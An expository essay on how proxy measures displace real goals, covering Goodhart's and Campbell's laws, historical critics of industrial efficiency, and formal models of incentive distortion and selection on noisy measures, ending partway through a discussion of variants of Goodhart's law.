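# How proxy objectives displace human goals and reduce human agency in economic and technical systems

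## What does it mean for people to serve a proxy?

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of something they want but cannot easily measure. Schools use test scores as a proxy for education, and governments use economic output as a proxy for prosperity. Economists, psychologists, philosophers and, more recently, artificial intelligence researchers have described a similar problem. Once rewards depend on a proxy, it can rise while the thing it stands for stays the same or gets worse. People who work to raise the proxy may then do little good for anyone, including themselves.

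Customers ring a bank's call centre because something has gone wrong and they want it fixed. The manager cannot see which problems have been solved, so she judges the clerks by calls handled per hour. Suppose a clerk is eight minutes into a call about a missing payment. He thinks he could find it in another ten minutes, but his rate is slipping, so he tells the caller that the money will probably turn up in a few days and takes the next call. The call counts as handled, and if the money does not turn up and the customer rings again, the second call counts too.

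This clerk is imaginary, but such arrangements are common. Long Finance's *Hard Performance Targets* describes a financial-services call centre that monitored the number of calls and sent hourly reminders to staff who were falling short.

### Goals, proxies and the systems that reward them

Here, a *goal* is what the people concerned want from an activity, on reflection, including the parts they cannot easily measure. In the call centre, the goal is solved problems. The *proxy* is the measurable quantity the manager uses in place of the goal to judge, reward or steer the clerks. In this case, it is calls handled per hour.

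An *optimising system* is any arrangement that selects or rewards whatever scores higher on some quantity. Firms, markets, public agencies and computer programs can all be optimising systems. Nobody has to intend the result. Even if no clerk ever changes how he works, a manager who keeps the fast clerks and lets the slow ones go each year will end up with more clerks who end calls early.

*Human agency* is people's capacity to set their own goals, to affect outcomes in line with them, and to revise both. The clerk would be exercising it if he decided that the missing payment was worth ten more minutes and spent them on it. When he hangs up instead, he is *serving the system*, which means acting to raise a proxy when the action does not advance his own goals or those of the people the proxy was meant to benefit. Hanging up does help him keep his job, but only because the bank counts calls.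 If the bank stopped counting them, ending the call early would help neither him nor the caller.

Whether a proxy has failed depends on whose goal counts. The bank's owners may care mostly about the cost of each call, and calls per hour is a fairly good guide to that, so the metric has not failed them. The callers want their problems solved, and a better measure of solved problems would not resolve the conflict between their goal and the owners'. Some complaints about metrics are really about who gets to choose the goal.

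### Why organisations use proxies

The bank doesn't just count solved problems, mostly because nobody there knows how many there are. The payment may turn up next week or never, and only the caller will find out. Social statistics usually have the same limitation. According to *Lessons Learned from the History of Social Indicators*, *indicator* technically means a set of statistics that stands in for phenomena that are "not directly measurable".

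Judging work directly gets harder as an organization grows. A manager with six clerks can listen to their calls, but a manager with six hundred in three cities has to compare people she has never met and rely on supervisors who would each mean something different by a good call. A call count means roughly the same thing in all three cities, and an auditor or head office can verify it without knowing anything about missing payments. A clerk whose supervisor dislikes him can also point to it in his defence.

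These advantages have a drawback. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) argues in *Value Capture* that institutions need measures they can apply at scale, pass between departments and keep in their records, and that this need pushes them away from whatever is subtle or changes with the situation. So a number is easy to pass between offices partly because it leaves out the details of the case, which in the call centre are what the caller rang about.

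### What Goodhart and Campbell said

The best-known warning about proxies came from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, many central banks tried to control inflation by using the quantity of money, which they thought they could manage, as an intermediate target. Each country tended to choose the measure of money that had kept the steadiest relationship with national income, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), the British economist Charles Goodhart acknowledges that the oil shock and other upheavals of 1973–74 would have weakened them somewhat anyway. But he found it remarkable that the worst breakdowns seemed to occur in the measures the authorities had chosen as targets.

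Goodhart said at a conference in Sydney in July 1975 that a regularity someone has observed in the statistics "will tend to collapse" once people lean on it to control something. A bibliography from the Reserve Bank of Australia, which hosted the conference, identifies his paper on British monetary management as the first reference to Goodhart's law. He describes the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. Radix UK's *Big data* quotes him as saying that he is better known for it than for perhaps hundreds of academic articles.

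The claim is about cases where two quantities have moved together in the past, an authority pushes on one to move the other, and the link breaks. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the law applies to real regularities, which depend heavily on the institutions in force when statisticians collected the data. In the call centre, before the manager set any target, the clerks who handled the most calls may well have been the ones who knew the bank's systems best, which would have made the rate a fair sign of skill. Once pay depends on call rate, a clerk can raise the rate without skill.

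Goodhart later attributed the collapse to the way people respond. Once an authority tries to control people, they have a reason to change what they do, which is also the core of the economist Robert Lucas's critique of policies that extrapolate from past behaviour. But Goodhart thought his point was somewhat more general, because the authorities respond too. Having set a target, they want to show that they have met it, and they may not intervene when they notice someone manipulating the result. The call centre equivalent is a manager who suspects that staff are hanging up early but still sends the good figures to head office.

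Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on methods for evaluating social programmes, reached a similar conclusion by another route. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits the two men with noticing the problem independently, Campbell first. In *Assessing the impact of planned social change*, Campbell (1979) stated what people now call Campbell's law: the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the temptation to tamper with it becomes, and "the more apt it will be to distort and corrupt" the activity that people use it to monitor.

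Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, though he took it seriously. In one case, similar to that of the imaginary clerk, an employment office judged its staff by the number of cases they handled, and the staff responded with quick, ineffective interviews. Judging staff by the number of people they placed in jobs, which sounds like a better proxy, led them to concentrate on the easiest applicants and neglect those who most needed help. Campbell also compared Chicago's vote count with its census. People in the region trusted the census but not the vote count, even though the vote count had elaborate protections and the census had hardly any. Campbell thought they were right, because jobs, money and power depended on the votes, while until recently nobody had used the census for political decisions and so nobody had much reason to tamper with it.

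The second half of Campbell's law covers damage to the measured activity itself, which Goodhart's sentence does not. A central bank loses a tool when its forecasting relationship collapses. In the employment office, the activity itself got worse, which harmed the people looking for work.

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not either man, wrote the line now usually called Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It appeared in *‘Improving ratings’*, her 1997 paper on audit in British universities. She cited Hoskin (1996), who had given the law in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". As Parker points out in *Goodhart’s Law*, Strathern was talking about examination results. In her next sentence, she wrote that the more everyone expects an upper-second-class degree, the less well that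 result distinguishes one student from another.

Goodhart and Campbell both made claims about degree, a point lost when people quote the slogan by itself. Goodhart said "tend to" and Campbell said "the more". A measure can become a worse guide and still be good enough to use. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) call the general process *proxy failure*. They argue that whenever someone rewards or selects on an imperfect proxy, a pressure arises that tends to make it a worse approximation of the goal, but that the failure is often only partial. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, add that later writers have stretched the name "Goodhart's law" to cover several distinct kinds of failure. The most useful sense of the term is probably the modest one, that a measure tends to become a worse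 guide to the goal once people use it as a target.

### How people lose agency

Goodhart and Campbell focused mainly on measures and the activities around them. The people doing the work can lose agency in at least three ways, which are easy to confuse because the behaviour may look the same from outside.

A person can keep her own aims but lose the freedom to act on them. The clerk who winces as he hangs up is in this position, and institutions can be too. Nguyen draws on research by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder into the *US News & World Report* rankings of American law schools. Before the rankings, schools pursued different missions; some trained lawyers for the corporate world and others served poor communities nearby. After the rankings began, a school that kept an unusual mission fell in them, and then its donations and student interest fell too. Its administrators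 could still believe in the old mission while working to raise the school's ranking. If the rankings disappeared, at least some of them would probably return to it.

A person may instead adopt the target as an aim. Most of the applicants in the same research seemed to care about the rankings directly. They wanted to get into the "best" school, and they let the list decide what "best" meant instead of asking what they wanted from a legal education. Nguyen calls this *value capture*, in which a ready-made and usually simplified outside measure comes to dominate someone's reasoning about what matters. A captured clerk is pleased to have worked fast and does not think about the missing payment. Scrapping the target would not immediately restore his old concern. Whether he has lost agency is more open to argument, since people may adopt whatever aims they like, and Nguyen counts even willing adoption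 as capture. On the definition above, it depends on whether he can still step back and revise the aim.

An organisation can also remove people from a decision altogether. Suppose that the bank replaces its clerks with a program that closes any call it is unlikely to resolve within six minutes. No clerk is pressured to hang up or has come to prefer it, but there is also no clerk who might hear that a caller's rent depends on the payment and decide to break the rule. The caller also loses a person to argue with. Under the hypothesis of *gradual disempowerment*, something similar would happen to whole societies, with people losing influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step as AI replaces their participation.

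In the same building, one call count may constrain the clerks and capture their supervisor while the bank is shopping for the program.

### When a proxy helps

Calls per hour is a reasonable thing to count. Slow clerks lengthen the queue for everybody, and someone who waits forty minutes and gives up gets no help. Up to a point, faster clerks probably solve more problems. Where that point lies depends on how many of the hurried callers have to call back.

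A good proxy can also let people do things that they otherwise could not. Nguyen, whose paper is mostly a warning, gives the example of someone who wants to be healthier in a sense that is hard to put into words and no use as a guide on a busy day, so she counts her steps. After a few months she asks whether she feels better and whether her body works better, then keeps the count, changes it or drops it. He also imagines a law-school applicant who wants to campaign for immigration reform. She consults the rankings because a well-known school would bring her influence, but she will accept a lower-ranked school if it teaches the work she wants to do. Both get more of what they want by using a crude number because they judge the number by their fuller aim. Manheim makes a similar argument about organisations. He says metrics are useful for measuring systems and motivating people, and the damage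 comes from applying them naively, although he thinks some forms of the problem are unavoidable.

Every proxy is imperfect, so finding that one is imperfect settles very little. We have to ask when a proxy stops serving its goal, which depends on how loosely the two are connected and how hard people optimize for the proxy. We also have to ask when people can no longer correct it. The manager of the call centre could read the complaints on Monday and drop the hourly target by Friday, but only if the complaints reach her, she still cares about them, and head office lets her.

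## What did earlier critics of efficiency say had gone wrong?

From the mid-nineteenth century onward, many critics argued that industrial society was losing the ability to drop a target, which the call centre manager still had. They thought that factories, markets and governments pursued output and efficiency past the point where these did people any good. Some thought factory owners did this knowingly, while others thought nobody understood what they were doing.

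Earlier critics of efficiency made four main claims: industry fits workers to machines, means turn into ends, no one is in charge, and people lose the ability to imagine alternatives. Each claim depends on different evidence, so a critic may be right about one and wrong about the rest.

### Workers fitted to machines

Karl Marx argued in *Capital Volume One* (1867) that a worker uses his tools in a craft, but in the factory "the machine makes use of him". A craftsman sets the pace of his tools. In a cotton mill, one steam engine drove many machines through shafts and belts, and the workers minding them had to keep up.

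Workers lost control of the pace partly because they had become easy to replace. Once a machine held the tool, much of the skill of handling it passed to the machine. Young people could learn to mind a machine quickly, and since the engine ran no matter who stood beside it, an owner could change the workers without stopping work. Marx pointed to the mill owners who did this between 1848 and 1850, when they ran their machines with relays of workers.

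His evidence came largely from official reports. After Parliament cut the working day in the mills from twelve hours to ten, the owners sped up the machines. One type of spindle turned 5,000 times a minute in 1839 and 6,000 times in 1862. William Ferrand, a member of Parliament, said in 1863 that a worker who had once minded two looms with two helpers now minded three alone, and sometimes four. Ferrand was repeating what workers' delegates had told him, but the factory returns show a similar trend. Between 1856 and 1862, silk mills increased their spindles by 27 per cent and their looms by 16 per cent while cutting their workforce by 7 per cent. The factory inspectors approved of the shorter day, but they too thought the new pace was harming workers' health.

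Marx blamed this on how capital used machines, not on the machines themselves. Andrew Ure, an enthusiast for the factory system, had described the factory both as workers cooperating to run a system of machines and as a vast automaton with workers among its organs. Marx thought that the first description could fit any large-scale use of machinery and that the second fitted its use by capital. The same loom could shorten the working day or lengthen it, depending on who owned it and why. If he was right, the mills were not a case of proxy failure from the owners' point of view, because the owners wanted profit and got it, and had never taken the workers' goals into account.

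In *Principles of Scientific Management* (1911), the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor defended much of what these critics feared. He thought industry wasted enormous amounts of human effort. Workers in any trade had picked up their methods from one another, so a workplace might contain fifty or a hundred ways of doing the same small job. He wanted managers to collect this knowledge, study it and turn it into rules that would "replace the judgment of the individual workman". Managers would plan each man's work at least a day ahead and usually give him written instructions covering the task, the method and the time allowed. If he finished correctly and on time, he would earn 30 to 100 per cent more than his ordinary wage.

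At the Bethlehem Steel Company, about 75 men were loading pig iron onto railway cars. By Taylor's account, each man loaded an average of about 12½ tons a day and earned $1.15 a day. Taylor's team decided that a first-class man should be able to load 47 tons. They watched the men for several days, picked four who looked strong enough, and began with one Taylor called Schmidt. They offered Schmidt $1.85 a day if he would lift, walk and rest exactly when told to, with "no back talk". His pay would rise by about 60 per cent and his output by about 275 per cent, so the company would pay him about four cents a ton instead of nine.

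Critics often quote Taylor's remark that "in the future the system must be first", but he added that the first object of a good system was to develop first-class men. He described the purpose of management as the greatest prosperity for both employer and employee, and insisted that no task should injure a worker's health. Schmidt was building himself a house before and after work and may well have been glad of the extra seventy cents.

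He would still have lost the standing to say that a rule was wrong, a loss his wage does not reflect. Taylor claimed that the man best suited to a job lacked the education or ability to understand the science behind it. Under the older arrangement, by Taylor's own account, the workers together knew more about the work than their managers did, and managers had to win their cooperation. Collecting that knowledge in a planning office removed one of the workers' few advantages. The pig-iron story itself is also doubtful. In *Taylor's Pig-Tale* (1974), Charles Wrege and Amedeo Perroni compared Taylor's versions of it with company records and found that the versions differed from one another and from the records.

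Better machinery has not always left workers with less say over the pace and method of their work, so this claim does not hold everywhere. Marx described the engineers and mechanics who looked after the machinery as a numerically unimportant class, and he expected factory work to sink towards one low level. But in rich countries, machines later took over much of the work of tending machines, and technical and professional jobs multiplied. The claim is more accurate for particular workplaces, including some where software now sets the pace as the engine once did.

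### Means that turn into ends

People can control their own work and still spend it on something pointless. The German sociologist Max Weber, who died in 1920, gave later critics the terms for this problem. He called an economy *formally* rational to the extent that people can and do make its decisions by numerical calculation. He called it *substantively* rational to the extent that it provides a group of people with what they need, judged by some set of ultimate values. He left open which values those should be, so an egalitarian and an aristocrat could both judge the substantive rationality of the same economy and would disagree about the result.

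A bakery that knows its costs to the penny scores well on formal rationality. If a hungry family down the road has no money, the bakery's accounts won't record their hunger. Talcott Parsons, the American sociologist who introduced Weber's work in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, lists this among three reasons why formal and substantive rationality conflict. Production follows demand backed by money, and money isn't necessarily distributed as anyone's values require. Accurate calculation also needs real prices, which come from competition, and no ethical standard determines who loses. Finally, it needs firms to have settled control over their materials, premises and workforce, so it depends on discipline that workers may dislike.

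Weber thought that the conditions for calculating well conflicted with some of what people want, so better accounting would not remove the conflict. He also thought that money was the most efficient instrument of economic calculation, and that people offended by the results would respond by interfering with markets. In *Max Weber's Types of Rationality*, Kalberg complains that commentators have narrowed Weber's idea, which covered four types of rationality (practical, theoretical, substantive and formal). The narrower version was more useful as a criticism. Ian Angus describes Weber's account of rationalisation as a crucial reference point for later diagnoses of modern life.

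In *Eclipse of Reason* (1947), Max Horkheimer, a German philosopher who had fled the Nazis, argued that people had once expected reason to tell them which goals were worth having, but now expected it only to find efficient ways of reaching the goals they already had. Suppose a town council is deciding whether to build a road. An engineer can show that one route is cheaper than another. But if someone asks whether the town needs more traffic, the council treats this as a matter of taste that reasoning can't help with. The existing goal then survives because the council won't count any argument against it. Horkheimer described a real habit but overstated how far it had spread. People have continued to change public goals by argument, for instance on civil rights and clean air.

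In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the American mathematician Norbert Wiener warned people to make sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. He used W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish on a magic charm for two hundred pounds and receive it as compensation after their son dies in an accident at his factory. The charm grants exactly what they asked for, which did not include their son's safety. Wiener argued that a machine also works towards its purpose as stated, and may act so fast that its owners find out too late to intervene. He had already raised a similar worry about organisations in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), where he wrote that an organisation that uses people as "cogs and levers and rods" counts as a machine even though its parts are flesh and blood.

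Unlike Wiener, who saw the mistake as present from the start, Ivan Illich, an Austrian-born priest and social critic, thought that a useful tool could later defeat its purpose, once people used it past a certain point. He made this argument in *Tools for Conviviality* (1973) and applied it to cars in *Energy and Equity* (1974). He estimated that a typical American man spent more than 1,600 hours a year on his car, including the time he worked to pay for it, and travelled about 7,500 miles, which is less than five miles an hour. The first cars saved their owners time. As more people bought them, the roads filled up and shops and jobs moved further apart, so drivers came to need their cars to reach them.

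The calculation is usefully provocative, but it counts everything people give up to drive and only one benefit, the miles they travel. It leaves out, for example, the better job that a car lets someone reach. Illich's thresholds can at least be tested, and his dates for medicine have held up poorly. He thought that patients began to have a better than even chance of benefiting from a doctor around 1913, and that by the mid-1950s medicine was crossing a second threshold, beyond which it did growing harm. Life expectancy at birth in the United States has since risen from about 70 to nearly 80. Medicine accounts for only part of that rise, but the rise is hard to reconcile with his second threshold.

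In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner named the general process *reverse adaptation*, which Mars Hill Audio summarises as the adjustment of human ends to match the technical means available. People revise what they want to suit a tool that someone has already invested in, rather than looking for a tool to get what they want, as they normally would.

One of Winner's examples, published a few years later, is the mechanical tomato harvester that University of California researchers developed. The machine was rough on the fruit, so breeders produced tougher, less tasty tomatoes. It was also expensive and worked best on large farms. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 by 1973, although total production rose. Winner put the number of lost jobs at about 32,000 by the late 1970s. He didn't think anyone had plotted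 this. The researchers, breeders and large growers each did their jobs, and tomatoes came to be judged partly on whether they could withstand machine harvesting.

Still, most of these tomatoes went to canneries, and the harvester may have been an improvement for ketchup buyers who cared more about price than about the texture of fresh fruit. Whether people changed their ends to suit the machine depends on what they wanted from tomatoes before it arrived, and on whether they would want that again if the machine were no longer cheaper. People who keep an expensive system after it stops giving them what they originally wanted, and find a new purpose for it, have probably undergone reverse adaptation, while those who readily abandon it have not.

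### Is anyone in charge?

The tomato story has no villain, and several critics thought this was typical. In *Erewhon* (1872), the English novelist Samuel Butler gave an early and unusually clear explanation of how it could happen. He had published a first version of it in a Christchurch newspaper in 1863, while living in New Zealand, as an article called "Darwin among the Machines". In the novel, a traveller reaches a country whose people long ago destroyed their advanced machines after reading a treatise called "The Book of the Machines".

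The treatise describes machinery as something that evolves. Machines cannot compete or reproduce by themselves, so people do it for them. A manufacturer buys the better loom and scraps the worse one, because a rival who does so first will undersell him. Looms get better every year, and more people spend their lives feeding, repairing and tending them, though nobody is trying to improve machines for the machines' sake or to turn people into their attendants. This process is an optimising system in the sense used here, with the manufacturers doing the selecting.

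*Erewhon* is a satire, and the Erewhonians spend years arguing over whether their ban on machines should include a certain mangle. Another of their writers disputes the treatise, arguing that machines are extra limbs, so a man with a spade has simply grown a longer arm. This argument is fair for a spade but less convincing for a spinning mill, because the workers who run the mill don't own it.

Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist and lay theologian, turned the idea into a theory of modern society. In *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954, he used the word *technique* for any method that people have worked out rationally for the sake of efficiency, including methods of administration, advertising and teaching. He argued that technique grows without anyone planning it. New methods combine with old ones to make further methods possible, and they also cause problems that people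 try to solve with more methods. Cars cause traffic jams, for example, so cities hire traffic engineers. Ellul added that once people can measure which of two methods is more efficient, they no longer choose between them in any real sense, because the result determines which one they use. The American sociologist Robert Merton, quoted by Mars Hill Audio, observed that technique turns means into ends until know-how "takes on an ultimate value".

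The Frailest Thing's *Reframing Technocracy* quotes Winner asking "What governs?" instead of who governs, the usual question in political science. He meant to ask whether certain requirements control an advanced society regardless of who holds office. For example, a new transport minister may dislike cars, but she inherits suburbs that people can't reach without them.

Lewis Mumford, an American historian of technology and cities, did not accept this. In *The Myth of the Machine* (1967), he argued that the first great machine was made of people. He called it the *megamachine*, the organised mass of labourers, overseers and scribes with which the pharaohs built the pyramids. The workers were its parts, but the pharaohs were clearly in charge. Mumford thought that modern states and corporations had rebuilt the megamachine with better equipment, and he tried to identify the people who controlled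 it.

Marx cited James Nasmyth, the inventor of the steam hammer, who told a government commission that after long strikes by engineers in 1851 he brought in self-acting machine tools that a boy could supervise. He cut his adult workforce from 1,500 to 750 and increased his profits. Nasmyth bought the machines because he wanted workers who were easier to manage, and nothing about the tools forced him to.

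The usual objection to Ellul, and sometimes to Winner, is that they were *technological determinists*, who believe that technology develops by its own logic and that society is forced to follow. Ellul denied this. He wrote that his forecast would fail if enough people became aware of the threat and decided to assert their freedom. But he didn't describe how they might succeed, so his denial does little to answer the objection.

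A better objection comes from case studies of how technologies took shape. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker examined the early bicycle. The high-wheeled model of the 1870s suited athletic young men who enjoyed the speed and the risk, but many women and older men wanted transport and considered it dangerous. For some years it competed with lower-wheeled designs, and no engineer could have said which was better without first deciding whom the bicycle was for. The air-filled tyre began as a way to reduce vibration, which racing cyclists did not regard as a problem. They laughed at the tyre until riders using it started to win races. Then they wanted it for speed, and the modern low-wheeled bicycle prevailed.

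In this case, what counted as efficient depended on which users' views were considered, and the automatic choice of the best method that Ellul described never happened. The case is good evidence against the view that technology has one path, but it is less informative about a cotton mill. People who disliked the high-wheeled bicycle could refuse to buy one, whereas a spinner who disliked the self-acting mule could refuse to work with it only by giving up her wages. Winner later criticised this kind of research for following the groups that influence a design and neglecting the people who are affected by it but not consulted.

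Nasmyth's example does not quite refute Ellul's claim that no one is in charge, either. If Nasmyth had kept his 1,500 men, a competitor might have bought the tools and taken his customers. Ellul's claim allows for many people making decisions, provided that none of them could have decided otherwise for long. Refuting it requires an example of someone who stopped or redirected a profitable or prestigious technology with lasting effect.

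One such case came in 1971, when the United States Congress cut off funding for a supersonic airliner despite the work already done and competition from Britain, France and the Soviet Union. The ten-hour day is a bigger case. A mill owner who shortened his hours alone risked losing business to his neighbours, but Parliament could shorten everybody's. Marx, a critic of Parliament, reports that English industry then grew faster than it had under the twelve-hour day. So the claim seems too strong about whole societies, though it is more plausible for individual firms and for industries that can move out of a legislature's reach.

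### Alternatives that people stop considering

A legislature can redirect a technology only if somebody thinks of asking it to. Herbert Marcuse, a colleague of Horkheimer's who settled in the United States, argued in *One-Dimensional Man* (1964) that people in rich societies were becoming less likely to think of asking. He attributed this less to the silencing of critics than to societies producing so many goods, and teaching people so effectively to want them, that opposition came to look unreasonable. Someone satisfied with a car and a well-equipped kitchen has little reason to question the system that supplies them.

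Marcuse took a detailed example from a study of the Hawthorne Works, a Western Electric factory near Chicago, where researchers had interviewed workers about their complaints. One worker said that the piece rates on his job were too low. When the researchers asked further questions, they learned that his wife was in hospital and he was worried about the bills. They concluded that his complaint was really about his personal finances. Marcuse objected that the original sentence had been about everyone on that job and had implied that the rates should be raised. The researchers' method was accurate, and their version of the complaint was more specific and easier to check, but it left out the criticism of the factory and implied only that one man needed help.

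It's a good example of how measuring something can narrow what people can say about it. As a theory of whole societies, though, Marcuse's argument is hard to test. He can say that society will absorb any protest, and that people who say they are content have learned false needs. Something must be able to count against the theory, and the obvious candidate is an alternative that people thought of, fought for and obtained, such as environmental law in the decade after his book appeared. His book also sold very well and made him a hero to student radicals, which would be odd if nobody could imagine a different society.

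Illich offered a more modest version that holds up better. He described a *radical monopoly*, in which one kind of product changes people's surroundings until they can't manage without it. In a city built for cars, someone whose job is twelve miles away by motorway can still imagine walking to work, but she can't practically do it. This claim is easier to test, because a researcher can count how many jobs or shops a person can reach on foot.

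The Canadian-American philosopher Andrew Feenberg, a former student of Marcuse, accepted that technology embodies particular interests but rejected the conclusion that nothing can be done. In *Questioning Technology* (1999) and earlier books, he argued that designs carry the values of whoever had influence when engineers settled on them, so a wider public can change the designs by gaining influence. One of his cases is the Minitel, a small terminal that the French telephone service began giving to households in the early 1980s. Its planners intended it for looking up telephone numbers and other information. Users discovered that they could also send one another messages, which the planners had not offered as an option, and this became one of the terminal's most popular uses.

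Feenberg also discussed the nineteenth-century fight over factory labour. Opponents of regulation said that industry needed long hours and child workers. Once the law changed, employers found other ways to run their mills, and later generations regarded child labour as intolerable instead of efficient. The opponents had mistaken one arrangement for a technical necessity. Feenberg's examples are successes, so they show that the public can sometimes reshape a design, but not how often it tries and fails. The Minitel's users also had an advantage over the mill workers, since the telephone service made money when they stayed connected.

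### What the extra output bought

Marx opened his chapter on machinery by quoting John Stuart Mill, who thought it questionable whether all the mechanical inventions yet made had "lightened the day's toil of any human being". That doubt was reasonable when Mill's book first appeared in 1848, but it no longer is. *Working Hours*, by Charlie Giattino, Esteban Ortiz-Ospina and Max Roser for Our World in Data, shows that the average worker in Germany put in 3,284 hours a year in 1870 and 1,354 in 2017, a fall of almost 60 per cent. Hours fell by about 40 per cent in Britain, and from roughly 3,100 to roughly 1,760 in the United States.

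People also live much longer. Life expectancy at birth in England was a little over 40 in 1870 and is now about 80. Clean water, vaccines and better food account for much of that, and a poor country would have struggled to pay for them. Most people would want these gains on reflection, and they reach far beyond the owners of factories. They are hard to reconcile with the claim that the pursuit of output has served no other goal.

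Starting the comparison in 1870 makes industry look slightly better than it should. The historian Hans-Joachim Voth estimated earlier working hours in England from the statements of court witnesses, who often mentioned what they had been doing at the time of a crime. He found that hours had risen substantially between the middle of the eighteenth century and the early nineteenth. Some of the later fall therefore reversed an increase that came with early industrialisation. The figures also measure time, not effort, so they can't be used to determine whether a modern hour of work is harder than the hours Marx described. Part of the German decline is due to the growth of part-time work.

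Better machinery made a shorter working day affordable, but in the English mills it took an Act of Parliament to make owners grant one, and they responded by speeding up the machines. Unions and governments won the eight-hour day in much of Europe around the end of the First World War. The market also helped, since workers with rising wages can afford shorter hours and employers competing for workers have a reason to offer them. Defenders of efficiency are right that the gains were real and large, but their case is weaker if they mean that the gains would have come without anyone demanding them.

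Marcuse and Mumford argued that people receive comfort and security so long as they want only what the system can supply. Mumford called this abundance a "magnificent bribe." But if shorter hours and longer lives are a bribe, it is hard to say what would count as a genuine benefit. Time off fits their argument especially poorly, because people can spend it on things that no firm sells, including political opposition.

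Hours have also stopped falling in some places while output has continued to grow. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a century people might work about fifteen hours a week. Output per hour in the United States has roughly doubled since 1980, but the average worker's year is only slightly shorter. It is hard to tell from Americans' behaviour whether they would rather have more goods than more time, because an employee can usually decide how to spend her wages but can rarely work two-thirds of the hours for two-thirds of the pay in the same job.

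## Why does optimising a proxy stop serving the goal?

Like Illich's tools, measures can help up to a point and then defeat their purpose. Economists, statisticians and computer scientists have worked out fairly exactly some of the conditions under which this happens. Cheating makes it worse, but it can happen without cheating. In several of their models, everyone is honest and the measure is good at first.

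### Effort moves to the part that counts

Suppose a clerk in the bank's call centre has ten units of effort each hour. He puts x into speed and the other 10 − x into care, such as reading the caller's account history. The manager can see only how fast he works, so her proxy is x. The goal is to solve problems, and the number he solves is √(x(10 − x)). The formula is invented, but it reflects his need for both speed and care, since he solves nothing if he puts no effort into one of them.

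| Effort on speed (the proxy) | Effort on care | Problems solved (the goal) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

The proxy rises all the way down the table. The goal rises with it up to 5, then falls. The number of solved problems drops by a fifth between 5 and 8, and then to zero at 10. If the manager chose her measure when most clerks were between 2 and 5, her records would show speed and solved problems rising together, with no sign of the later fall.

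In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published the standard model of this problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*. In their model, an employer pays a worker who divides his effort among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. Economists already had a reason to keep bonuses small, because results depend partly on luck and most workers dislike risking their pay. Holmström and Milgrom added that a bonus also affects how the worker divides his effort. If effort on one task makes effort on another more tiring, rewarding the measurable task draws effort away from the rest.

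Their starkest result concerns a worker who will happily do a certain amount of work for a fixed salary and doesn't mind how he divides it between two tasks. If the employer can measure only one task, but the job is worthless without the other, the employer does best to pay no bonus, even if the worker is indifferent to risk. On a salary, the clerk will put five units of effort into each task because the manager asks him to and he has no reason to refuse. A bonus of a penny a call gives him a reason to favour speed and he has no reason not to, so he moves all ten units to speed and the number of solved problems drops from five to zero.

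Most clerks care at least a little about the caller, which reduces the harm. Suppose this one values each solved problem as much as one unit of money, and the bank pays him b for each unit of speed. He then picks the x that makes √(x(10 − x)) + bx as large as possible. With no bonus he chooses 5. With b at 0.1 he chooses about 5.5 and solves almost as many problems as before. With b at 0.75 he chooses 8 and solves a fifth fewer problems than with no bonus, and at 1.33 he chooses 9 and solves two-fifths fewer. In this example, a weak incentive does much less damage than a strong one.

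So far the bonus has only moved effort around, but it may also make the clerk work harder, which is usually why a bank offers one. If he goes from ten units of effort to fourteen and puts ten into speed and four into care, he solves √40 problems, or about 6.3, compared with 5 on a salary. The model is therefore an argument against strong incentives only where they mostly redirect effort. In the model, splitting the job could also help. One group of clerks could answer balance enquiries for a bonus, since a quick answer there is usually a good one, while another traced missing payments on a fixed salary.

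### Selecting on a noisy measure

A manager may keep the clerks with the best scores without changing how anyone works. We can write each clerk's score as M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G is the goal (how good the clerk is) and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the error. The error includes luck, easy callers and anything else that changes the score without making the clerk better or worse.

Suppose that G and ξ are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and equal variance. Then the expected goal is half the score, because if all we know is that two interchangeable quantities add up to 4, we should expect 2 from each. A manager who takes scores at face value will be disappointed, and more so the higher the score. But a clerk who scores 4 is still better on average than a clerk who scores 2, so selecting for higher scores still helps. When the variances differ, the expected goal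 is the score multiplied by Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ)).

Extreme values are very rare in a normal distribution but much more common in heavy-tailed ones, such as the power laws that roughly describe large fortunes and city sizes. Suppose the clerks differ little in real ability, but the errors in their scores are heavy-tailed because a fault in the phone system occasionally logs one call as several hundred. The top scorer among ten thousand clerks will almost certainly be someone with a faulty line. Faults that are independent of ability are equally likely to affect good and bad clerks, so the bank can expect the top scorer to be only average in ability.

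The effect of selecting for a high score depends on whether the goal or the error has the heavier tail. If both are heavy-tailed in the same way, the expected goal is still half the score, by symmetry. But this average is misleading, because an extreme score usually comes almost entirely from either the goal or the error.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, turned these observations into definitions. They consider only the top fraction α of scores, say the top 1 per cent, and write m_α for the cutoff score. They use the correlation ρ_α = Corr(G, M | M ≥ m_α) to assess how well the measure M tracks the goal G within that group, and study how this correlation changes as α shrinks towards zero.

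- In the *weak* form of Goodhart's law, further selection on the measure is useless, because ρ_α is close to zero.
- In the *strong* form, further selection is harmful, because ρ_α is negative.
- In the *infinite* form, the goal gets worse without limit, so that E[G | M ≥ m_α] → −∞. (E[ ] means the expected value.)

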